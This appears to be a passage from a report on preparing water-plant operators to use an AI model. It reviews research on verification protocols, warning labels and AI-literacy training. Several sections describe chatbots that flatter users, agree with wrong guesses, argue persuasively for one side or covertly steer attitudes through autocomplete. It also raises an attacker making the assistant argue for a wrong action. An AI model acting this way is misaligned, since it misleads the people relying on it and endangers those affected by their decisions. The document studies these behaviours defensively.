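The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists "Avoid Personification" among its principles for approving AI in aircraft. Under this principle, engineers and regulators should treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. The FAA remarks that giving assistants names like Siri or Alexa may be good marketing but does not help assure the safety of a complex system. AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) reported that the roadmap appeared four years after the European aviation regulator introduced its own.

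The FAA objects to personifying AI for two reasons. Personification blurs responsibility by suggesting that the AI is responsible for what happens, when the people who design and maintain it are accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. It also gives pilots a false idea of how the system will fail. A tired colleague becomes slow and forgetful in ways that people recognise, while software may do a task perfectly for months and then fail in a way no human would. Pilots therefore need to understand that the system is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". The FAA applies this to its own vocabulary, accepting, for example, that AI can perform autopilot functions but not that it can be a copilot.

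The experiments described earlier found that names and avatars have little consistent effect on trust. They do not refute the FAA's argument, which is about responsibility and failure, because they measured neither. The FAA offers no data to support its principle, which guides the approval of aircraft systems, not the training of pilots. A plant that uses the principle to train operators would therefore be relying on the FAA's reasoning rather than on evidence.

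The remark about negotiation needs adjusting for a control room with an LLM in it, because an operator can argue with a chat assistant, and the assistant may well concede. But an assistant that drops its diagnosis because the operator objected has supplied no new information about the filter. A useful rule would allow operators to question the assistant to find out what to check, but not to treat the outcome of an argument with it as evidence for or against its diagnosis.

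In the roadmap, the FAA also wants people to handle problems between humans and automation with the methods aviation already has, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. By that standard, lessons on complacency belong in a plant's ordinary training. Lessons on AI that agrees with the user's guess or argues fluently for a wrong answer are better candidates for a special course, because a conventional alarm system does neither.

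### "Think First, Verify Always", step by step

Official advice covers what operators should know and check, but not in what order. Aydin's protocol, which has two steps and five principles, provides an order.

The user frames the problem and proposes a preliminary answer alone before consulting the AI. Aydin expects this to keep people practised at reasoning and to give them something to compare the AI's answer with. The user then checks anything important in that answer with an independent source, such as a trusted reference, a supervisor or a colleague, before acting on it. This check is a defence against what Aydin calls "authority hallucination", in which an AI confidently presents false information as if it were expert consensus.

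The five principles spread these steps over a whole organisation:

- *Awareness* means noticing that something may be AI-generated or manipulative. Aydin wants teams to compare suspicions and organisations to share what they learn about new threats.
- *Integrity* means checking that information is authentic, partly by tracing where it came from and who has changed it.
- *Judgment* means pausing to assess an AI's output before acting. Aydin would build the pause into the work with prompts, checklists and deliberate delays.
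- *Ethical responsibility* means weighing privacy, consent, fairness and the prevention of harm.
- *Transparency* means recording what was decided and why.

Aydin condenses them into a motto, "We Detect, Verify, Decide, Act Ethically, and Show Our Work".

Parts of this suit a control room better than others. Aydin's advice on awareness includes spotting unnatural phrasing and flaws in fake videos, which is irrelevant to operators who already know their assistant is an AI. They need to notice when a piece of advice bears on a decision with serious consequences. The record of reasons is a better fit because it resembles the log that many control rooms already keep.

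Verification depends on how independent the source is. Aydin describes a hypothetical attack in which a researcher receives three messages about the same finding in one week, which appear to come from a colleague, a newsletter and a conference organiser. One attacker sent all three. Checking whether the sources agree would make things worse, because the attacker has arranged the agreement. The researcher would be safer finding a source that nobody had offered. Likewise, a plant supervisor who has asked the same AI assistant as the operator is not an independent source.

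There is also a gap between the two steps, because thinking first gives the operator a view and Aydin does not tell users to withhold it when they ask their question. In the number puzzle described in the previous section, participants had, in a sense, thought first, but they told the chatbot their guess and it gave them examples that fitted. An operator who types their view into the chat could be misled in the same way and become more convinced than before. A protocol for conversational AI therefore needs a step in between, in which the operator asks the question without revealing the answer they expect.

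### The trial

On 9 May 2025, Aydin recruited 151 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 41, and about four in five were employees. Aydin randomly assigned 76 to a three-minute lesson on the protocol and 75 to a three-minute lesson on protecting devices, covering updates, passwords, backups and networks. Everyone then answered the same 18 questions, which took a median of just under 13 minutes.

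Participants assessed eight short factual statements, such as a report of liquid water on Pluto, and five more that appeared beside an image of a source. They also chose a response to each of three suspicious emails. Finally, they answered one question about what a company should do about employees who seemed likely to click on phishing emails, and another about what to write down first after an incident.

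| Principle tested | Questions | Protocol lesson | Device lesson | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.17 |
| Integrity | 5 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 0.001 |
| Judgment | 3 | 84.7% | 76.0% | 0.064 |
| Ethical responsibility | 1 | 52.0% | 36.0% | 0.046 |
| Transparency | 1 | 84.2% | 81.3% | 0.64 |
| All questions | 18 | 65.3% | 57.4% | 0.0017 |

The people who took the protocol lesson, which was three minutes of reading, scored 7.9 percentage points higher overall, or about 1.4 more questions right out of 18. The gap between the groups was about half the typical spread of scores within them (*d* = 0.52). A difference this large would seldom arise by chance if the lesson did nothing (*p* = 0.0017).

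The results for the separate principles are weaker. Only two of the five have a *p* value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing five principles gives five chances of a fluke, and only integrity passes the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by five, to 0.01. Aydin nevertheless begins the conclusion's summary of results with a 44% improvement in ethical decisions. That figure is the relative increase from 36% to 52% on one question, for which Aydin accepted three of the five possible answers.

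Aydin also reports that trained participants were "significantly less likely" to choose an option that involved monitoring employees' emails. The percentages correspond to 17 of 76 trained participants and 24 of 75 people in the comparison group. A standard test of two proportions gives a *p* value of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the difference.

A larger problem for operators is that the lesson did not teach the first step as Aydin defines it. In the paper, thinking first means working out a preliminary answer before using an AI. In the lesson, participants instead read that they should pause before responding to an urgent request and ask themselves whether it was unusual. That is good advice about suspicious messages, but the trial provides no evidence about forming a view before consulting an assistant. Other researchers have tested that idea in experiments discussed later,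 with the changes to procedure.

The trial did not involve an AI assistant either, so participants did not encounter an AI's advice, warmth or agreement. The emails resemble one of the four situations in which an operator might receive a false message, that of an outsider posing as a supervisor. The statements somewhat resemble another, an unintended error. The trial did not cover flattery or hidden aims.

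Participants could also answer some questions correctly by repeating what they had just read. In the lesson, Aydin told them to confirm requests through a different channel and to use official contact information. For all three emails, the best answer was to check through official channels. The lesson on transparency recommended recording the steps taken to verify information, and one of the accepted answers to the transparency question was to record those steps. Correct answers to these questions show that people could remember the advice for a few minutes and match it to a situation, but not that they would call to verify a request on a busy evening.

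Aydin describes the comparison lesson as mainly about devices, but it included a short phishing module that warned about urgent requests and slightly altered sender addresses. This partly trained the comparison group for the email questions. A group without such training might have done worse, which would have made the protocol look more effective.

### Better judgment or more doubt?

A lesson that tells people to verify everything could raise scores just by making them more suspicious. If most of the claims in a test are false, someone who doubts them all will score well without having become any better at telling true claims from false ones.

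Aydin does not report results separately for true and false statements, but the appendix gives scores for each statement. It has no answer key for the 13 factual statements, so the true/false classification here is a reconstruction. Two of the eight statements on awareness are well-established facts: the Hubble telescope went into orbit in April 1990 aboard *Discovery*, and 52.5 million Americans watched the last episode of *Friends* in 2004. The other six look invented, including a claim that an AI association discovered America.

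The five statements on integrity came with sources, which makes most of them easier to classify. One gives the title of an annual list as "50 Brilliant Women" in AI ethics, but the source has 100. Another puts Americans' use of digital devices at 7.5 hours a day, but the source has more than 8. A third lists a Turing Award for Sam Altman, who is not on the list of winners. A fourth, that over 60% of companies use AI in security, seems to agree with its source. The fifth, about fraud against older people, is unclear from the appendix and is left out below.

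Trained participants did better than the comparison group by an average of 7.5 points on the nine statements that appear false and by 3 points on the three that appear true. This looks more like careful reading than blanket suspicion, which should have lowered their scores on true statements. The clearest case is the statement about companies and AI security, which 80.3% of the trained group and 80.0% of the comparison group got right, while the trained group did 9 to 18 points better on the three statements that contradicted their sources.

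This evidence is still thin. There are only three true statements, and with about 75 people in each group, a difference on any one of them must reach roughly 14 to 16 points to stand out from chance. The results also vary from statement to statement in ways that nothing in the lesson would explain, with trained participants 11 points better on *Friends* and 2 points worse on Hubble. The email results don't strengthen the evidence, because checking was the best response to all three, so someone who phoned the sender of every email would have scored full marks.

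A trial that could settle the question would include equal numbers of sound and false messages and impose a penalty, such as lost time, for each check. Researchers could then count the errors participants avoided and the good advice they rejected, both of which any measure of discernment has to combine.

Aydin acknowledges several of the trial's limits. It measured effects immediately after the lesson, so it cannot show how long they last. It recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Most of the questions concerned awareness and integrity. The trial also used an online survey, which does not reproduce the pressure of a real incident. Aydin tried to compensate by writing realistic scenarios, some of which mentioned time pressure. Aydin also calls for longer field studies.

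The case for brief training is that it takes little time and money. Aydin argues that lack of time is one of the main reasons organisations do not adopt security training, and that a lesson of a few minutes that relies on habits instead of expensive tools can reach a whole workforce quickly. Aydin would also like AI companies to show users the phrase "Think First, Verify Always" in place of generic disclaimers. A three-minute lesson needs only a small benefit to justify itself, and a plant loses little by trying one. But drawing and testing a sample and writing down a first view take time on every occasion, which tempts people to skip these steps. Aydin's description of awareness also calls for recurring simulations and repeated practice, so even under Aydin's proposal the three-minute lesson is only a start.

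### The protocol written out for the water plant

A plant that wants a routine now can take the independent sensor from the agencies' advice and the order of steps from Aydin's protocol, then add a neutral question because of the experiments on agreement. Nobody has tested this combination, so a plant should treat it as a draft and try it out in training before relying on it.

Each step in the table gives the operator a real choice, and skipping it leaves a trace. The traces matter because a supervisor cannot see whether an operator followed the instruction to "think first". The example is deciding whether to keep a filter in service after its turbidity reading starts to climb.

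| Step | What the operator does | The choice | Sign of a skipped step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Checks whether the decision is on the plant's list of serious ones | If it is, go to step 2. If not, use the assistant as usual | A listed action in the control log without a matching entry for this protocol |
| 2. Think first | Reads the trends and writes down the likeliest cause and one alternative | Failing filter, faulty sensor or "cannot tell" | No first view, or one with a later time than the assistant's answer |
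| 3. Ask neutrally | Gives the assistant the readings and asks what could explain them | Ask, or go straight to the sample | The operator's own theory appears in the question |
| 4. Verify | Draws a sample by hand and tests it on a separate meter | If there is time, wait for the result. If not, take the filter out of service first and test afterwards | No test result, or a result that arrived through the assistant |
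| 5. Decide | Acts on the result | Cloudy: filter out of service. Clear: keep it running, call a technician about the sensor and sample again. Unclear: treat as cloudy | The decision to keep the filter running has an earlier time than the result |
| 6. Show the work | Logs the first view, the advice, the result and the reason for the decision | Mark the advice as right, wrong or not yet known | The reason repeats the assistant's wording, or all the entries date from the end of the shift |

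The first step keeps the protocol's workload manageable. Operators should not have to decide in the moment whether an answer feels suspicious, because a skilled manipulator's answer will not. The list settles this beforehand. It should be short, because if it covered every alarm, operators would fill in the entries mechanically or stop filling them in.

Operators can give "cannot tell" as their first view, because otherwise the protocol would push them to guess, and they might then defend the guess. Naming an alternative helps in a similar way, by giving them something to look for besides confirmation.

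In the original example, the operator might have asked whether that sensor was malfunctioning again. Under step 3, the operator might instead ask, "Turbidity after filter 4 has risen for 20 minutes while the other filters are steady. What could cause this, and what would distinguish the causes?" Asking what would distinguish the causes prompts the assistant to suggest things to check. The assistant may still identify a sensor fault as the most likely cause, and it may be right.

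Step 4 must cover cases where there is no time to check, because that is when people will most want to take the assistant's word. The plant decides in advance which error it prefers, in this case an idle filter over cloudy water. This is also the most practical application of Aydin's ethical principle in a control room, since the customers who would drink the water have no say in the decision. If other filters are already out of service, removing one more could threaten the supply, so the operator should call the supervisor instead. A real plant would also write its own turbidity limits and its regulator's rules into step 5. The operator samples again because one clear sample cannot guarantee that the water will stay clear for the next hour.

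The log for an evening that goes well might look like this, with invented times. At 19:02 the operator notices the rise, and at 19:04 writes "filter probably failing, sensor possible". At 19:06 the assistant attributes the rise to the sensor and mentions that the sensor drifted in the spring. The operator has time to check, and at 19:15 the sample comes back cloudy. At 19:16 the filter is out of service, and the operator marks the advice as wrong. If the sample had been clear, the entry would have recorded that the assistant was right and the operator's first view was mistaken. The log needs both kinds of entry, because recording only the assistant's failures would teach operators to distrust it more than it deserves.

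Messages from people need a separate rule. If someone who seems to be the shift supervisor calls or writes to say that the filter should stay in service, the operator calls the supervisor back using the number in the plant's directory. The absence of an outgoing call indicates that nobody checked. This rule is the part of the protocol closest to what Aydin tested. When participants considered an email in which a chief executive asked for gift cards, 80% of the trained group chose to check in person or through official channels, compared with 65% of the others.

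All of this assumes that operators are allowed to act on what they find. The European rules for high-risk systems call for authority and support as well as training, and a plant would be wise to provide all three even if its assistant is exempt. An operator who needs a manager's permission to take a filter out of service will find it easier to agree with the assistant. Support includes practical matters such as where the sampling tap is. If the tap is a ten-minute walk away, an operator working alone at night will skip step 4 when busy, however well they have learned it. Moving the tap or adding a second meter would fix this.

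## Warning operators before they use the assistant

The protocol for the water plant takes an operator several minutes and requires a walk to the sampling tap. A warning takes a few seconds to read, and someone at the plant has to write it only once. Researchers have tested warnings about AI on thousands of people, with conflicting results. Two teams used a short text to cut an AI's influence by roughly a quarter to a half. Three others found no reliable effect on the AI's influence, although in one case people trusted the AI less.

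The participants were online volunteers, not operators, and they mostly discussed politics or personal conflicts, which can't be settled by checking an instrument. A few experiments have tested disclaimers on advice about questions with a correct answer, which is closer to an operator's situation.

### Warnings that reduced an AI's influence

Psychologists use the term *forewarning* for telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, drew on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist a message more when they recognise that its source wants to persuade them. They warned people in one short paragraph that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and may present only one side of an issue. They added that LLMs sometimes make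 honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The researchers instructed the AI to argue against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Across both experiments, people who had read the warning changed their attitudes 48% less than people who had not (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

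The warning had a small effect, reducing attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points, so dividing the two figures gives a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. Orchinik and Rand got a half because they calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument before averaging. The 8.4-point figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warning almost certainly helped, but "half" is a rough estimate.

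General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people from persuasion without putting them off AI altogether. That would help a plant that wants operators to keep using sound advice, but the experiments could not directly test whether warned people do so, because the AI always argued for an opinion and never gave advice that was right or wrong.

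The other successful warning shows why this matters. For DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held and most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to bring them round to the economists' view while staying truthful. Beforehand, each person saw one of four things:

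- nothing
- a notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth"
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party the person opposed
- the same warning with details of the political donations or remarks of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party

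The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and the version without Altman cut it by 23%. The general notice about bias had almost no effect. In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. This fits the idea that forewarned people resist by arguing back.

However, they were resisting a truthful case for the expert consensus. The share of people who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the warning made people's judgment worse. An operator who reacted the same way to a correct diagnosis of a failing filter would rely too little on the assistant, and might see this as good independent judgment.

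### Warnings that left it intact

The simplest disclosure is a label saying that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but some participants saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and others saw no label. The arguments raised support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet it changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, which is well under half the effect.

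Calling the AI an expert may have offset some of the suspicion. Other results on AI labels are mixed, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. In one experiment, people found identical arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people rated the AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

Operators already know that their assistant is an AI, so a label saying so would add little. A description of how it misleads people should be more useful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Most participants saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said only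 that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less keen to use it again. But neither reliably made people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the conflict.

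The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effects on trust were small, at 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the two sycophancy banners also made people feel slightly less in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The confidence intervals for the two self-judgment estimates extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the banners could still have a small but useful effect on how people judge themselves. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, at least for the most severe banner, where the interval ends below 0.15.

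An AI can also influence people while helping them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Some of them were shown suggestions for continuing their sentences, from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. This happened even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

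In the second experiment, with 1,097 participants, the team warned some people before they wrote and debriefed others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. It is not entirely clear what the warning said. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people the AI would be biased. The difference matters because someone who expects random mistakes has no reason to watch for a steady push in one direction.

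People sometimes notice a slant without being warned, but this may not protect them either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot correctly called it biased afterwards, but their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of people who had not noticed. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. Some participants may have recognised the slant because they felt it influencing them. Participants also judged the chatbot only after the conversation, so the study cannot show whether they noticed the bias in time to resist it.

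### What might explain the split

The experiments differ in the content of the warning and in the way the AI exerted its influence.

| Experiment | Content of the warning | How the AI influenced people | Less influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt an AI to persuade | Open argument in a chat | Yes |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI's training data favours the other party | Open argument in a chat | Yes |
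| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI may have some bias | Open argument in a chat | No |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | A single written argument | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The AI is biased, or may make mistakes | Suggestions during writing | No |
| Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues | The AI may agree when the user is wrong | Agreement and validation | Not reliably |

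Warnings may need to mention an intent to persuade, but no experiment has compared the same text with and without that statement. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned intent and worked, while the failed ones apparently did not mention it. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison's shorter party warning also worked, and it described the AI's bias as inadvertent. Both successful warnings conveyed that the AI may push in one direction, not merely that it may be wrong. Even that may not explain the difference, because Naaman recalls that his team's failed warning also mentioned bias.

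The form of influence fits the table better. People can look for flaws in an open argument, as the forewarned participants in the economics experiment did, but they have much less to argue with when the AI completes their sentence or tells them they were right. Experiments support part of this explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that reading the AI's arguments as a fixed list moved participants less than writing with its suggestions did, so writing with the AI has an effect beyond that of the arguments. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their attitudes from it, but the experiments were not designed to find out which.

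Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery influences people by making them feel understood and cared for. Their warning banners did not change that feeling, which is consistent with the suggestion but does not prove it. They also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Warnings can work in political discussions, so their failure here means that personal subject matter is probably not the whole reason the banners failed. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by trying one warning against several forms of influence.

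A warning's effect may also depend on whether people think it applies to them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues point to the *third-person effect*, people's tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide the best evidence because they randomly assigned people within the same experiment to a general notice or a personally relevant one. Only the relevant notice worked. However, it told people that the AI favoured the other party, so loyalty to their own side could also explain the result, and the extra arguing in the transcripts fits that explanation at least as well. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one tied to the current conversation. None of the teams reports asking participants whether they thought the warning applied to them.

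Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Orchinik and Rand could detect a shift of 2 points partly because they recorded attitudes before and after the conversation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked people only afterwards how right they felt, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Imprecise measurement cannot explain the AI label's poor result, because Gallegos and colleagues estimated its effect quite precisely.

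For the water plant, the form of influence is the most worrying of these explanations, because warnings have worked least well against the kind of influence its assistant has when it agrees with an operator who suspects a faulty sensor. The plant would be unwise to let a warning banner replace the protocol steps that have the operator write down a first view and ask a neutral question.

Trust is a poor guide to influence here too. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, influence fell without a clear fall in trust. The sycophancy experiment found a fall in trust but no clear fall in influence, and in the economics experiment both fell. People can think less of a source and still find its argument convincing. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that this is especially likely with the logical, evidence-based arguments that LLMs tend to make, because these seem credible whoever wrote them.

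### Disclaimers on advice that can be right or wrong

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most informative experiment for operators, because the experiment separates good advice from bad. The researchers gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and asked them how many beans were in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

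The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, the researchers defined three levels of following the advice, based on how far people moved towards it.

| Task | Followed advice that would have helped (without → with disclaimer) | Resisted advice that would not have helped (without → with disclaimer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% → 71% | 44% → 56% |
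| Jars, any move towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 15% → 22% |
| Jars, more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 39% → 47% |
| Jars, almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 68% → 79% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. People without it were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, and people with it were 1.62 times as likely (*p* = 0.04). Those with it also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. But the study made several comparisons, each person answered only two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers.

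On the jars, the disclaimer mostly made people more cautious. By the strictest measure, they resisted bad advice 11 percentage points more often and adopted good advice 8 points less often, though the second change could be due to chance. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. If an operator and an assistant disagreed 100 times and the assistant was right in 90 of them, the jar figures would mean that the disclaimer led the operator to reject about one more wrong recommendation and about seven more right ones. If the logic figures held instead, the operator would reject more wrong recommendations and accept more right ones.

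It is unclear why the tasks gave different results. Bo and colleagues note that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have adopted it as a shortcut and others ignored it. It may also be that a reminder to verify helps only people who can verify. Participants could check the advice on a logic question by rereading the question, but they could not see many of the beans in the jars. If that is the reason, a disclaimer at the water plant would help only operators who could check the assistant's advice with the sampling tap and the separate meter. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is itself a way of making people think. The disclaimer might therefore help less when an operator goes to the assistant first.

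A more familiar disclaimer did worse in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). The standard warning did not change how much diagnostic advice the students took, according to a review of the field by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Medical students are a closer match for operators than people discussing politics, because they too must combine technical knowledge with a machine's diagnosis.

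The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed record of the measures it covers. It considers information on where a system tends to fail more promising. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. At the water plant, a description might read, "This assistant often mistakes a failing filter for a faulty sensor."

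Blanchard and colleagues also separate three things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they still act on it. At the water plant, an operator might read the banner and doubt the diagnosis but have no time to draw a sample. Another might draw the sample in the wrong place and find nothing wrong. In both cases the warning would have made the operator more sceptical without protecting the water supply. Most of the studies in the review recorded only what people finally did, so when a warning failed, it is hard to tell at which step.

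### Choosing the wording, timing and repetition

Given this evidence, a warning for the water plant should be specific about the assistant's failures, mention that it may push in one direction, and end with something the operator can do. It might read:

> This assistant sometimes blames the sensor when the filter is failing, and it tends to agree with the cause you suggest. A fault or an attacker could also make it argue for the wrong action. For decisions on the plant's list, test a sample by hand before you act on its advice.

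Nobody has tested this text. The plant should base the first sentence on its own trial of the assistant on past events, and drop any part of it that the trial does not support. If the trial also shows that the assistant is reliable at some tasks, such as summarising alarms, it makes sense to mention that, so that the operator knows when checking is worth the time.

The plant should not copy the party warning by presenting the vendor as an opponent. That approach reduced persuasion, but the AI in that case was arguing for the expert view, and the Nordic grid operators in Svensson's survey were already uneasy about the reliability of automation. Praise from management can have the opposite effect and make operators trust the assistant too much. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post a disclaimer often promote the same system as reliable. Operators who are told at the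 launch that the assistant is like an experienced coworker have good reason to treat the banner as a formality.

Managers might also want a disclaimer for legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it offers much, and cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. That case concerned a customer, not an employee, but it doesn't help a plant that hopes to shift responsibility to operators who read the disclaimer.

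Both successful warnings came immediately before the conversation, and explanations afterwards have done little. The debrief after biased autocomplete had no effect, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar result for shopping. More than 2,000 people chose a book after talking to an AI, and when the researchers then told them about its steering, the share who kept their choice fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the version of the AI. So if a plant discovers that its assistant has been giving slanted advice, an email to the operators is not enough. They should remake the affected decisions from the original readings, preferably with someone who has not seen the advice.

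Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need the warning at the moment they see a biased suggestion. Warning them then would mean attaching alerts to individual messages, a change to the interface that needs its own evidence.

Repetition is the least studied of the three choices. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning before a single conversation, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues kept theirs on screen throughout one, and Bo and colleagues attached theirs to every piece of advice in a session of about ten minutes. None of these experiments covers a second day, so they don't show how well a warning works over a year of shifts. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers with 52 respondents, also leaves the effect of repeated exposure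 to future work.

Control room operators may already face hundreds of alarms an hour, and alarm fatigue will probably make them stop noticing a permanent banner within weeks. It seems better to show the warning when an operator first uses the assistant, and again when the vendor updates the model or the plant finds a new weakness, with the new part at the top. After the first time, the warning would appear only when something had changed, so operators would have a reason to read it.

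## Teaching operators how the AI works and how it persuades

A brief warning can tell an operator that the assistant tends to agree with the user's first guess, but it is too short to explain why, so the operator may not expect the same behavior with a pump or a dosing problem. Lessons try to supply that explanation. AI-literacy lessons cover how a language model works and where it fails, while inoculation lessons expose people to weakened examples of manipulation. Few researchers have tried either kind with a live assistant, and none of the learners in the studies described here were infrastructure operators.

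### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, created a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which the learner plays a language model in training. It follows the three stages by which developers usually turn a model into a chat assistant:

- *Pretraining.* A model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Learners pick the best continuation from several candidates. Some examples contain gender stereotypes or manipulative language, so learners see that a model absorbs these from human writing.
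- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learns to answer questions by imitating sample answers. Learners do the same, and also produce messages about losing weight that persuade through logic or credibility.
- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback.* The model learns to give the kind of answer that people prefer. Learners compare two acceptable answers and choose the one that a reward model, a program that scores answers, would rate higher. They also see how a model uses emotional appeals and personalisation.

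After each choice, learners see their score change and read a short explanation. They can put further questions to an AI tutor.

Learning about the three training stages would give an operator reasons not to judge an answer by its tone. A model trained to continue text plausibly can name a plausible cause for rising turbidity even without evidence for it. If people preferred answers that agreed with them, the last stage will have rewarded agreement.

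Fan and colleagues tested the tutorial on American adults, with 274 in the final sample. They randomly assigned people to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three persuasive agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped the person book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". No real money was involved, but the researchers asked people to act as if it were.

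People who had used LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (*p* = .045). This means a smaller drop in the number of people persuaded. If 50 out of 100 people would otherwise be persuaded, about 37 still would be. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower odds.

It is unclear why the tutorial worked. LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but neither these ratings nor trust in AI predicted who resisted the agents. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate change, found no effect through either. The facts about how AI is trained may therefore have mattered less than the examples of persuasion, or than spending 15 minutes on an active task while the comparison group watched a video. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that separating these explanations requires a more closely matched comparison.

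The tutorial also made people harder to persuade for good purposes. The share of people persuaded was lower in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues concede that LLMimic may build resistance to legitimate and manipulative requests alike. They find it somewhat encouraging that people who had used LLMimic rated the hotel agent as more truthful. However, that rating measured whether people felt they had enough information to decide. The hotel agent also often relied on biased information and appeals to scarcity, so the higher rating is weak evidence that people had become more discerning.

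### A short text and a two-hour workshop

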